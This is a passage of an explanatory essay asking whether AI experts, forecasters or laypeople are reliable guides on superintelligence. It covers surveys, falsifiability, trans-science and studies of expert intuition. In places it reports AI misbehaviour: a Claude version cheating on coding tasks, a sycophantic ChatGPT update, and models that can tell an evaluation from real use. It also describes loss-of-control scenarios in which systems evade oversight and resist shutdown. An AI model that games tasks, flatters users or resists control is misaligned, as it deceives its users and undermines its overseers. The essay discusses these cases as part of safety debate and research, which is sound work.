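# Whether expert opinion is the right guide to questions about superintelligence

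## The question and the people called experts

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that would greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Nobody has built one, but companies and governments are making decisions about it, often relying on the opinions of specialists in artificial intelligence (AI). People disagree about how much to trust those opinions on this subject.

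The dispute starts from a difference in what can be tested. Suppose a company claims that its AI finds cancers in mammograms more accurately than a radiologist does. A hospital could check that next month by showing the AI and radiologists several thousand old scans from women whose later diagnoses it knows, then counting the mistakes on each side. Swedish researchers have gone further and tried AI-supported screening on about 106,000 women. If someone claims instead that a superintelligence would escape human control, nobody can test that before a superintelligence exists, and anyone who tested it afterwards might be unable to undo the result. Researchers can observe how present systems behave under supervision and argue from there. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, the evidence is still too limited to settle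 whether today's capabilities would grow into a loss of control.

### Superintelligence and AGI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave superintelligence its usual meaning. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) defines it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. It could run on a digital computer or on living tissue, and it might or might not be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and, although they can do things no individual can, they do worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a looser wording, which requires the machine to outperform humans in general by a wide margin. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) repeats that wording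 as a tentative definition.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) sets a higher bar. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it must do so in a tenth of the time or less. An AI that far outclassed every individual human but lost to a whole research field would pass Bostrom's test and fail this one. A system such as AlphaGo would fail both tests because its superhuman ability is limited to the board game Go.

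Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the more slippery term. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's. Current definitions differ in whom the machine has to match:

- Genewein and colleagues ask for the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.
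- Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, ask for the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they score across ten abilities such as reasoning, memory and visual processing.
- Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and the researchers directed and checked, ask for most economically valuable work, done at human level or above.
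- Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, whose 2023 definition appears beside its rivals in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), ask for an AI that beats even the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

The last of these comes close to superintelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that many people who now say AGI mean superintelligence. He distinguishes how general a system is from how capable it is, noting that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

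In this report, AGI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work, which is a workable middle reading of the term. Surveys often use other terms. Müller and Bostrom avoided both "AGI" and "human-level" because they expected them to provoke resistance, and asked about "high-level machine intelligence" that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. The choice of definition can change forecasts a good deal. Sarma and colleagues point to a survey in which the median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task.

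### Four questions that people run together

"What do the experts think about superintelligence?" is at least four questions, and someone well placed to answer one may have little to offer on another.

Whether superintelligence is possible is a question about physics, computer science and the nature of intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that the brain is a mechanical system, so a machine could in principle reproduce what it does, and that people could then extend and amplify the result. Genewein and colleagues add that software has advantages that grow with computing power. An AI can run faster, hold more in working memory and copy itself along with everything it has learned. They think it unlikely that AI would level off near human intelligence, though they stress that a superintelligence would face physical and mathematical limits. Someone could accept all of this and still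 expect superintelligence to be centuries away.

When superintelligence will arrive, if it does, depends partly on money, chips, energy and research progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware provides about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, investment grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms have the same effect as 3 times as much computing. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". It is harder to predict how much this growth will improve AI's abilities. If each new ability requires exponentially more compute than the last, progress will be slow. If AI speeds up AI research, which then produces better AI, progress could outrun any steady exponential. Genewein and colleagues do not claim to know which will happen.

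What a superintelligence would do depends on its goals, who directed it and whether they could stop it. The usual worry is loss of control. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, this could happen if systems became able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown. Experts differ widely on how likely that is. To separate outcomes from timing, Müller and Bostrom told their respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, and then to divide 100% among five outcomes running from "extremely good" to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The popular figure known as P(doom), a person's probability that AI ends in catastrophe, is often less carefully defined. Two people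 who both answer 10% may differ on whether they assume that someone builds the machine and on how many years ahead they are looking.

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each increase. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Whether perplexity tracks dangerous ability is a technical question, but how far to go beyond human intelligence is a question of values, which Altman and Brockman leave to society. Forecasts alone cannot decide what people should do about superintelligence. Sarma and colleagues observe that a government official and a venture capitalist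 could accept the same forecasts and still act differently, because they weigh security against innovation differently.

### Who counts as an expert

No agreed qualification makes someone an expert on superintelligence, and the choice of whom to ask is contentious. Müller and Bostrom polled four groups: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in AI. They got 170 responses. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only 29 came from leading experts, by which he meant the most cited authors. The largest group of responses, 72, came from the AGI conferences, whose participants are committed to pursuing general AI.

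Machine-learning researchers are the group surveyed most often. They know how the systems work, which methods have failed, and how fast results have come in their own area, but most do not study superintelligence as their main work. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues. They described these researchers as among the best placed to make educated guesses about AI's future, but wrote that, to their knowledge, the researchers have no unusual skill at forecasting.

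Staff at AI companies are often machine-learning researchers too, and they can see unreleased models, computing budgets and internal failures that outsiders cannot. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in its November 2026 report *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public has to take much of the finding on trust. Company staff also have salaries, shares and reputations that depend on what people believe about AI. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

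AI safety researchers study how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. For example, they test whether a model can distinguish an evaluation from real use, or whether it gets high scores without doing the intended task. Their work is the most directly relevant to what a superintelligence would do, but they examine current systems. Many of them probably chose the field because they already took the danger seriously, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks.

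Philosophers know how to work out what "intelligence" or "control" means in an argument, whether the conclusion follows, and which values the argument assumes. Müller and Bostrom write that the participants in their philosophy and theory conference mostly did no technical work in AI and were often critical of large claims about easy progress.

Economists know about how inventions take effect, including how quickly firms adopt a technology, which jobs it replaces, and where the remaining human tasks slow everything else down. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between technical capability, deployment, and the transformation of society. Economists have most to offer on the last two, and usually have to rely on others to predict what the machine will be able to do.

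Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of high accuracy on questions, mostly geopolitical, about events months or a few years away. They are good at turning scattered evidence into probabilities and revising them as news arrives. Most know about AI second-hand, and their record comes from a world without superintelligence.

The boundaries between these groups are loose. The people who signed Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI include machine-learning researchers, an economist, a specialist in intelligence testing and a former chief executive of Google. You also can't infer a person's view from their group. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

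### Deference and the vocabulary of forecasting

Deference means adopting a belief because an expert holds it, without judging the reasons oneself. A patient defers to a doctor when he takes an antibiotic because the doctor says the infection is bacterial. Someone who reads an AI researcher's argument and finds it convincing is not deferring, even if the researcher is famous.

A resolvable question has a date and criteria by which anyone can tell whether the forecast came true. "Will an AI score above 90% on a named test, under its published rules, by 31 December 2027?" is resolvable, unlike "Will AI soon be smarter than us?", which has no date or criteria. A question about AGI is resolvable only if the person asking it supplies a test because, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

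Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of such forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to estimate how likely a new event is. A planner who wants to know whether a bridge will run over budget can look up how many earlier bridges did. The choice of reference class for superintelligence is unsettled. Someone who groups it with electricity and the internet will start from a different expectation than someone who groups it with the arrival of a more capable species among less capable ones.

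### Where AI stands at the end of 2026

AI now has many abilities that recently seemed remote, and Genewein and colleagues list some of them. OpenAI's systems constructed a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, under an outside force, can break down in finite time. AI has translated a codebase of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks. In the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, it has found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand flaws that would let a user gain extra privileges.

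OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra has uneven abilities. In the September 2026 results that AGI Society collected, it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 41.4% on AutomationBench. After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and Brockman said he thought so too. Neither gave a definition or a test. Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas dates AGI to the language models of several years ago. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularized the term, finds that Astra speeds up his work but lacks a creative spark.

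Altman and Brockman describe superintelligence as something laboratories might still choose never to build, and Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough even for AGI. It is uncertain how long that will remain true. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, while Genewein and colleagues say present methods could reach their natural limits by the end of the decade.

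## The argument that superintelligence is not a scientific question

Because no experiment can yet settle when superintelligence will arrive or whether people could control it, some people conclude that AI specialists have no special authority on the subject. Set out in full, their argument is:

1. Scientists have authority over a subject only because their claims about it have passed tests that could have proved them wrong.
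2. Nobody can now test claims about superintelligence.
3. So nobody has earned scientific authority over those claims.
4. Where nobody has authority, a careful layperson may judge the arguments directly, without deferring to anyone.
5. So a careful layperson may judge the arguments about superintelligence directly.

The idea of testing here owes a lot to the philosopher Karl Popper, who proposed in 1934 that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that it rules out some observation that somebody could in principle make. For example, a black swan would refute "All swans are white", but almost any week would fit a horoscope's prediction of "a challenge at work".

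People who doubt superintelligence and people who fear it have both used this argument, often against whichever experts disagreed with them.

### How sceptics use it

Yarrow Bouchard gave a short version of this argument on 22 January 2026 on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site for people who look for the most effective ways of doing good. The thread began with *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, a post in which the philosopher Chappell (2026) argued that urgent research and precautions are justified even if there is only a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive. Another member, David Mathers, thought readers should move some way towards the views of credible people who take the possibility seriously.

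Bouchard agreed that anyone who disputes what at least 97% of climate scientists believe needs a lot of humility. But plenty of clever people have spent years studying UFOs without forming an expert community like that of climate scientists. In Bouchard's view, forecasts of AGI lack what makes climate science worth deferring to. "It's not exactly a scientific question," Bouchard wrote. If someone gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving within ten years and it does not arrive, they can still think that 2% was right, and so can someone who said 20% or even 60%.

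The web developer Maciej Cegłowski had made a similar complaint in a talk in Zagreb, published on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). He called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because people can reason about it at length but can't experiment on it with present technology. He also compared today's understanding of the mind to seventeenth-century alchemy. The alchemists experimented diligently and were right that matter consists of tiny particles, but their instruments were too imprecise to show that the products of a reaction weigh as much as the ingredients. They also put mercury at the centre of their system because it is the only metal that is liquid at room temperature. Cegłowski suspected that people who theorise about intelligence are also following some false leads and can't tell which they are.

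In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog, The Technium, *Wired*'s founding executive editor Kevin Kelly disputed the view of nine of the best-informed people in AI, who had agreed on a conference panel that superhuman intelligence was inevitable and near. He wrote that their view depends on five assumptions without evidence: that AI is already getting smarter exponentially, that it will become general-purpose, that silicon can reproduce human intelligence, that intelligence can grow without limit, and that a superintelligence could then solve most human problems. His main objection was that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus on one scale. When Kelly asked AI experts for evidence of exponential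 growth, they agreed that they had no metric for intelligence. He called superhuman AI a religious idea "at this moment", but granted that he could be wrong and that its probability was above zero.

Parts of Kelly's case have weakened since. A machine that outperformed large teams of experts would meet Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence, even if nobody agreed on a single scale of intelligence. Kelly's claim that a general-purpose mind could not outperform specialised ones is harder to maintain now that general models do advanced mathematics and write software. His point about evidence has held up better. He coined "thinkism" for the belief that a superintelligence could cure cancer or understand ageing by thought alone, without the experiments scientists have always needed. The same caution applies to predicting by thought alone what a superintelligence would do.

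### How believers use it

Between 2011 and 2013, Alexander Kruel emailed AI researchers a set of questions about the risks of AI. He published their answers on LessWrong, a community blog where many members took those risks very seriously. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) later collected his questions. One respondent, the veteran AI researcher Pat Hayes, put the probability of human extinction from badly made AI at zero and called the idea ludicrous. He also declined to say when human-level AI would arrive, because he thought intelligence had too many aspects to be divided into levels.

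A LessWrong reader was unmoved, writing that narrow AI was a completely different subject from general AI and that experts were notorious for overestimating how far their expertise applied to loosely related areas. The reader added that Hayes's answers would have been far scarier coming from a respected researcher in general AI, who might actually build something dangerous.

The reader thought that Hayes was an expert in the wrong subject. Hayes replied by email that he knew the mathematical theories of ideal learning machines that LessWrong members thought important, but did not consider them directly relevant to AI practice. As far as he could tell, general AI had not yet achieved anything, so he thought it had no experts. He suspected that it existed as a separate field only because most experts in actual AI found the dystopian forecasts implausible.

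Some of the researchers Kruel approached said, unprompted, that they were not authorities. One replied that they were a roboticist, not a futurist. Another was all in favour of asking well-informed people for probabilities, but did not feel well informed enough to answer.

The same reasoning appeared years later in a comment on Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. The commenter expected working data scientists to give worse estimates of AI risk than philosophers who study it, because the systems data scientists work with have nothing in common with those that might become dangerous. The commenter added that nobody would have asked an average programmer in 1970 about computer viruses. *Against Conflating Expertise*, a LessWrong post, makes the milder argument that building AI and foreseeing its effects on society take different skills, so the historian Yuval Noah Harari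 may be better placed to foresee those effects than Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning.

Narrow and general AI were easier to separate when the best systems each did one thing. General-purpose language models then grew out of mainstream machine learning, the field whose members LessWrong readers had tended to discount. Building a system is still different from foreseeing its effects, and sceptics make this point too. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, published by Princeton's CITP, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Melanie Mitchell recall past overconfidence among AI experts and ask whether such experts are the right people to make predictions.

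### The case for asking AI researchers

Michael Winikoff, a professor of information science at the University of Otago in New Zealand, thought that the public was listening to the wrong people. His local newspaper had introduced Max Tegmark, who warned about superintelligence, as an AI expert. Winikoff (2017) pointed out that Tegmark is a physicist, and that nobody asks a physicist how to engineer a bridge. He argued that relevant expertise matters, though he did not claim that experts are always right. People who work in AI know how hard general intelligence is, he wrote, because very clever people had been trying to build it for over 60 years. He wrote that experts generally do not believe in superintelligence, and cited a survey in which machine-learning researchers gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving within 45 years and thought explosive progress after that possible but improbable.

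This argument gives AI researchers authority whether they doubt superintelligence or worry about it, and several of the best known have since become more worried. It also fits badly with another passage in the same article, where Winikoff writes that we simply do not know whether intelligence has an upper limit. If nobody knows, the researchers' doubts about superintelligence can't rest on knowledge of such a limit. Their experience is better evidence about how difficult the next advance will be than about how far AI can eventually go.

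Alexander had already answered a demand for relevant experts from people who dismissed the risk from AI. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, posted on his earlier blog Slate Star Codex in May 2015, he recalled that around 2007 people dismissed the subject because only "random Internet crackpots" believed in it. After Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk said they were worried, the objection became that they were not real AI researchers. Alexander therefore listed AI researchers who had made strong statements about superintelligence or its dangers, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Richard Sutton, co-author of the most-used textbook on reinforcement learning; and Shane Legg.

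A commenter replied that such a list proves little. The commenter argued that plenty of astrophysicists believe there is or was microbial life on Mars, probably because people who hope for it choose that career. Alexander answered that someone may distrust AI researchers as biased or everybody else as ignorant, but that a person who does both has "successfully ruled out ever trusting anyone". Another commenter saw no contradiction in doing both, because two groups can be unreliable for different reasons, and added that if nobody can define intelligence, perhaps the subject has no experts.

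The second commenter's reasoning is sound, and it implies that nobody is an authority on superintelligence. Anyone who accepts this has to apply it evenly, so they cannot dismiss Russell's worry as speculation and then cite LeCun's lack of worry as a scientific conclusion.

Mathers took a position between the two. He granted on the EA Forum that it is hard to tell how much deference people deserve on subjects that fall between textbook science and the plainly supernatural. But AGI, unlike astrology, breaks no known law of physics, and some of the world's most technically accomplished companies are trying to build it. He expected those companies to exaggerate but still thought their efforts were some reason to take AGI seriously.

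### Authority without a direct test

The argument assumes that scientists have authority on a claim only if it has been tested. Cegłowski opened his talk with a case that suggests otherwise. Before physicists tested the first atomic bomb in 1945, some of them asked whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if two nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough, they can fuse into magnesium and helium and release 17.7 million electronvolts of energy. If that energy heated the neighbouring nitrogen enough to fuse too, the reaction would spread around the world.

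Only an atomic bomb would produce the temperatures in question, so the physicists could not try this on a small scale first and relied on calculation instead. A fire spreads only if the burning region gains energy faster than it loses it, so they compared the energy fusion would release with the energy the hot gas would radiate away. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the analysis in a 1946 Los Alamos report and concluded that the losses would exceed the gains at any temperature. They added that the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations, and that further work was highly desirable.

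A layperson in 1945 would have had good reason to trust the physicists over a careful outsider. Nobody had ever tested the physicists' claim, but they had tested many of the laws they based it on. Cegłowski says they were confident because the laws of nuclear reactions were straightforward and fairly well understood.

Such calculations can still go wrong when experts leave something out. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing. They were among the world's leading specialists, and the physics they were using was much better understood than intelligence is.

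Experts can therefore have authority on questions that no one has tested, when well-tested theory covers them. AI researchers have some theory of this kind, and can predict fairly well how a language model's errors in predicting text will shrink as its developers use more computing power. But they have no comparable law for predicting from those errors whether a machine would resist control, so their authority on that question is much weaker than the bomb physicists' authority on nitrogen.

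### Claims that nobody can check yet

Other sciences make claims about things that nobody can observe directly. Cosmologists can't rerun the Big Bang, but in 1948 Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman worked out that a hot early universe should have left faint radiation everywhere, and Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found it in the 1960s. Climate scientists can check old projections, even though nobody can yet measure the temperature in 2100. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues found that 14 of 17 projections published since 1970 matched later temperatures, after correcting for wrong assumptions about greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate.

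A theory about a distant or future event can be scientific if it also has consequences that people can check sooner. Sceptics would therefore do better to argue that theories about superintelligence lack such consequences than to object only that superintelligence does not exist yet.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make that objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone. The three have a stake in this, since they published the essay on the website of their company, Mechanize, and open it by saying that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. They ask what the theory predicts about earlier systems, because they agree it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence from a hostile superintelligence. If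 the theory makes no testable predictions about those earlier systems, they write, it is "functionally unfalsifiable".

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from existing systems. Their examples include a version of Anthropic's Claude that regularly cheated on coding tasks and a version of ChatGPT that became extremely sycophantic after an update. They say this is what one would expect if training gives AIs "alien drives" that mostly but not entirely coincide with helpfulness. Barnett and colleagues reply that cheating and flattery are thoroughly human, so the examples are evidence against alien drives. They also argue that the theory would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, yet the millions of people who use AI every day rarely, if ever, catch it doing so.

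These replies are hard to reconcile with the charge of unfalsifiability. If everyday experience with AI counts against the theory, the theory has consequences that people can check. The stronger part of the complaint concerns how Yudkowsky and Soares treat results. According to Barnett and colleagues, the two did not foresee today's language models or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, and afterwards said that their theory had been compatible with this all along. Popper worried about the same habit, because a person can protect almost any theory by reinterpreting it after each failure. The remedy is to write down in advance which results would count against the theory.

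A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected that its demand for evidence admits only empirical evidence and dismisses other kinds of argument. The objection is partly right, because mathematicians and philosophers can establish some things without experiments, such as that a plan contradicts itself. But "a superintelligence would kill everyone" is a prediction about physical machines. An argument from first principles can show that this could happen, though it is hard to say how likely it is without observations.

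One of the commenters on Alexander's post raised a deeper objection, also from Popper, that nobody can use scientific methods to predict what science will discover. Anyone who knew today what will be discovered next year would already have discovered it. If superintelligence needs an unknown breakthrough, it seems impossible to know when it will arrive. Popper's argument does rule out describing the breakthrough in advance, but people can still make and check rougher forecasts, such as how fast computing will get cheaper or how often a well-funded field produces major advances.

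### What a single probability can show

Probabilities like the one in Bouchard's example are hard to refute. Popper recognised that no finite series of results strictly contradicts a statement of probability. A fair coin, for example, can land heads a hundred times in a row. But in practice, he said, scientists agree to treat a sufficiently improbable result as a refutation.

Suppose that ten years pass without AGI. The forecaster who said 2% had given this outcome a probability of 98%, and the one who said 0.002% had given it 99.998%. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.02 to 1, which barely favours the more sceptical forecaster, so Bouchard is right about that pair. But a forecaster who said 60% had given the outcome only 40%, so it favours the 0.002% forecaster over this one by 2.5 to 1, which is modest but not negligible evidence. If AGI does arrive, the outcome favours the forecaster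 who said 2% over the one who said 0.002% by a thousand to one.

A single result is therefore weak evidence about a small probability when the event does not happen, and strong evidence when it does. Many results together can be strong evidence even when no event happens. Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance to each of 500 unrelated events. If those odds are right, about ten of the events should happen, and the chance that none happens is 0.98^500, or about 1 in 24,000. If none happened, that would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too high, even though each one was compatible with its result.

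Forecasting can be tested even when a single forecast is unfalsifiable, because people can check the forecaster or the method on many other questions. They still have to decide whether skill on those questions carries over. Someone who has predicted benchmark scores well for five years has shown knowledge of AI progress, which makes their date for AGI more credible. That record gives much less reason to trust their forecast of whether AGI would obey its makers, because none of the scored questions resembled that one. Bouchard also notes that forecasting research does not cover questions like this.

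### Trans-science

Questions about superintelligence fit a category that the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, described in his 1972 article *Science and Trans-Science*. He called a question "trans-scientific" if it concerns facts and can be stated in scientific language, but researchers have no practicable way to answer it.

One of his examples was the effect of very small doses of radiation. Scientists could estimate it by assuming that harm is proportional to dose, which implies that 150 millirem would raise the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. Weinberg calculated that researchers would need about 8 billion mice to check this directly with 95% confidence. Another example was the chance of a catastrophic accident at a nuclear reactor. To measure it, someone would have to build perhaps 1,000 reactors, run them for 10,000 years and count the accidents.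 Weinberg also included some questions of value, such as which kinds of science most deserve support.

The question of whether a superintelligence would escape control resembles the reactor question, because no one can build a thousand superintelligences and count how many escape. Reactor engineers at least know how often valves and pumps fail, and can combine those rates into an estimate. They can never be sure, however, that they have thought of every way a reactor might fail. AI researchers have no agreed list of parts whose failures would add up to a loss of control.

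Weinberg still saw a role for scientists in trans-scientific questions. He thought that the public had a right to take part in debating them, and that scientists had a particular duty to say where science ends and trans-science begins, which takes expertise. A layperson can't tell unaided that the radiation experiment needs 8 billion mice rather than 8,000. Likewise, it takes someone who understands AI to say which claims about superintelligence rest on measurements and which on guesswork.

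The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio came close to this division of labour when he spoke to Canadian parliamentarians, offering expertise about how dangers could arise without claiming to know how likely they were. "Nobody has a crystal ball," he told them, according to the record on openparliament.ca, and he acknowledged that AI researchers disagree about which scenario to expect. But he said that computer science arguments explain how each of the dangerous scenarios could happen.

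### Whether laypeople may then judge for themselves

Even if nobody has scientific authority over superintelligence, it doesn't follow that a careful layperson can judge the arguments well. If no doctor understands a disease, the patient doesn't understand it either. Nobody would then be entitled to overrule laypeople, but that doesn't make them any more likely to be right. The reasonable response to a question without experts may be to stay very unsure.

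The sceptics disagree about what laypeople should do. A member called fergusq, who debated with Chappell and Mathers, wanted people to evaluate the arguments and not the people who give them. Cegłowski, who describes himself as incredibly persuadable, recommends nearly the opposite. He borrows the term "epistemic learned helplessness" from Alexander, who as a young man read many crank histories and found each one convincing, even though they contradicted one another. Alexander concluded that he could not trust his judgement of such arguments. Cegłowski therefore distinguishes an inside view, which considers the arguments, from an outside view, which considers the people making them. If strangers in robes made an ironclad case that a UFO was coming, he would take the outside view.

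The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the risks of superintelligence, defended the inside view in its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). It argued that many people had wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers because of that record would have lost money, and that betting well required looking at the engineering. MIRI accepted that a cranky appearance is some evidence against an idea, but held that "argument screens off evidence from authority", meaning that once you know the argument, learning who endorses it should not change how probable you think the idea is.

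That is correct for a reader who can assess the argument perfectly. Real readers make mistakes, as Mathers pointed out to fergusq, so an expert's opinion still carries information. Suppose an argument is as likely to be sound as flawed. A layperson who judges such arguments correctly 70% of the time thinks it is sound. An expert who is right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of the layperson's, thinks it is flawed. The layperson's judgment gives odds of 70 to 30 that the argument is sound. Multiplying these by the expert's odds of 10 to 90 gives a probability of about 21%, so the layperson should change their mind. If the expert is right only 60% of the time, the probability is 61%, and if the expert does no better than a coin toss, it stays at 70%.

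Nobody knows which of these figures to use for experts on superintelligence, or what the figure for laypeople is. People who distrust the experts for lacking a track record on the subject have none themselves. Besides making arguments, MIRI says that its side also looks good on surface appearances, and it names Russell, Legg and Geoffrey Hinton among the researchers who support its point.

Taking the outside view still requires judgement, because someone has to choose the comparison. Cegłowski compares believers in superintelligence to a religious movement awaiting the end of the world, while MIRI compares them to the Wright brothers. An economist writing in Jewish World Review suggests that the AI debate is still largely about priors, the assumptions people bring to it before they look at any evidence. Economists who argue about the minimum wage at least have comparable models and studies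 to discuss. The columnist admits that the question of who the experts on priors would be can't quite be answered.

Laypeople also have to take many technical steps on trust. The Prindle Institute (2023) observes that it would be odd to demand all of an expert's evidence in a field we know little about, since we would not understand it. For instance, Cegłowski argued in 2016 that neural networks are opaque once trained, so a machine would find nothing in itself to adjust repeatedly and could improve only by retraining on more data. MIRI answered that an AI could find a faster way to do the network's calculations, install the change and restart. To decide between them, a reader has to know how neural networks work or trust someone who does.

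## When expert judgment is reliable: theory and classic studies

Since laypeople have to take some technical points on trust, it helps to know when experts deserve that trust. Psychologists have compared the fields where experienced people judge well with those where they don't. Philosophers and sociologists have asked how an outsider can tell which experts to believe.

A beginner asked to group physics problems may put all the ones with ramps together, while a physicist groups the ones that can be solved using conservation of energy. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) treats this as a difference in kind, with experts attending to deep structure and novices to surface features. But someone can see a lot of structure in a subject and still predict it badly. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, therefore see a danger in recognising experts by how they reason. Their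 definition also requires an expert to repeatedly perform better than others.

### Practice and feedback

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came to the study of expert judgment with opposite experiences. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if they foresaw no problem. Other researchers in his tradition had studied neonatal intensive care nurses who could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't at first explain how, but when the researchers asked about particular cases, they found that the nurses were using cues, some of which were missing from the medical literature. A few of the cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

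Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he knew each one and could tell how they would do in combat. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He named this feeling the illusion of validity.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions for reliable expert intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain cues that reliably predict what happens next, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building probably shows signs before it collapses, and a fire commander can learn them over many fires. By contrast, public information is unlikely to predict how a share price will move, because traders would already have acted on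 it, so a stockbroker has little to learn from experience.

A regular environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but they learn which bets pay off over time. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments that teach people the wrong lesson "wicked".

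Experts can't tell how reliable they are from how confident they feel, because confidence often reflects how well their information fits together, even when that information is poor. They may also be skilled at one task and unskilled at another that looks similar. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed commercially but not whether its shares are underpriced. Success at the first task makes the analyst overconfident about the second. Klein found that weather forecasters and engineers usually decline to judge matters outside their competence. The roboticist who told Kruel that they were not a futurist did the same.

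These conditions apply to intuition, meaning judgments that come to mind without explicit reasoning. Physicists did not need experience with similar cases to calculate that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. But an AI researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% without any calculation is relying on intuition.

### Fields where experts do well and badly

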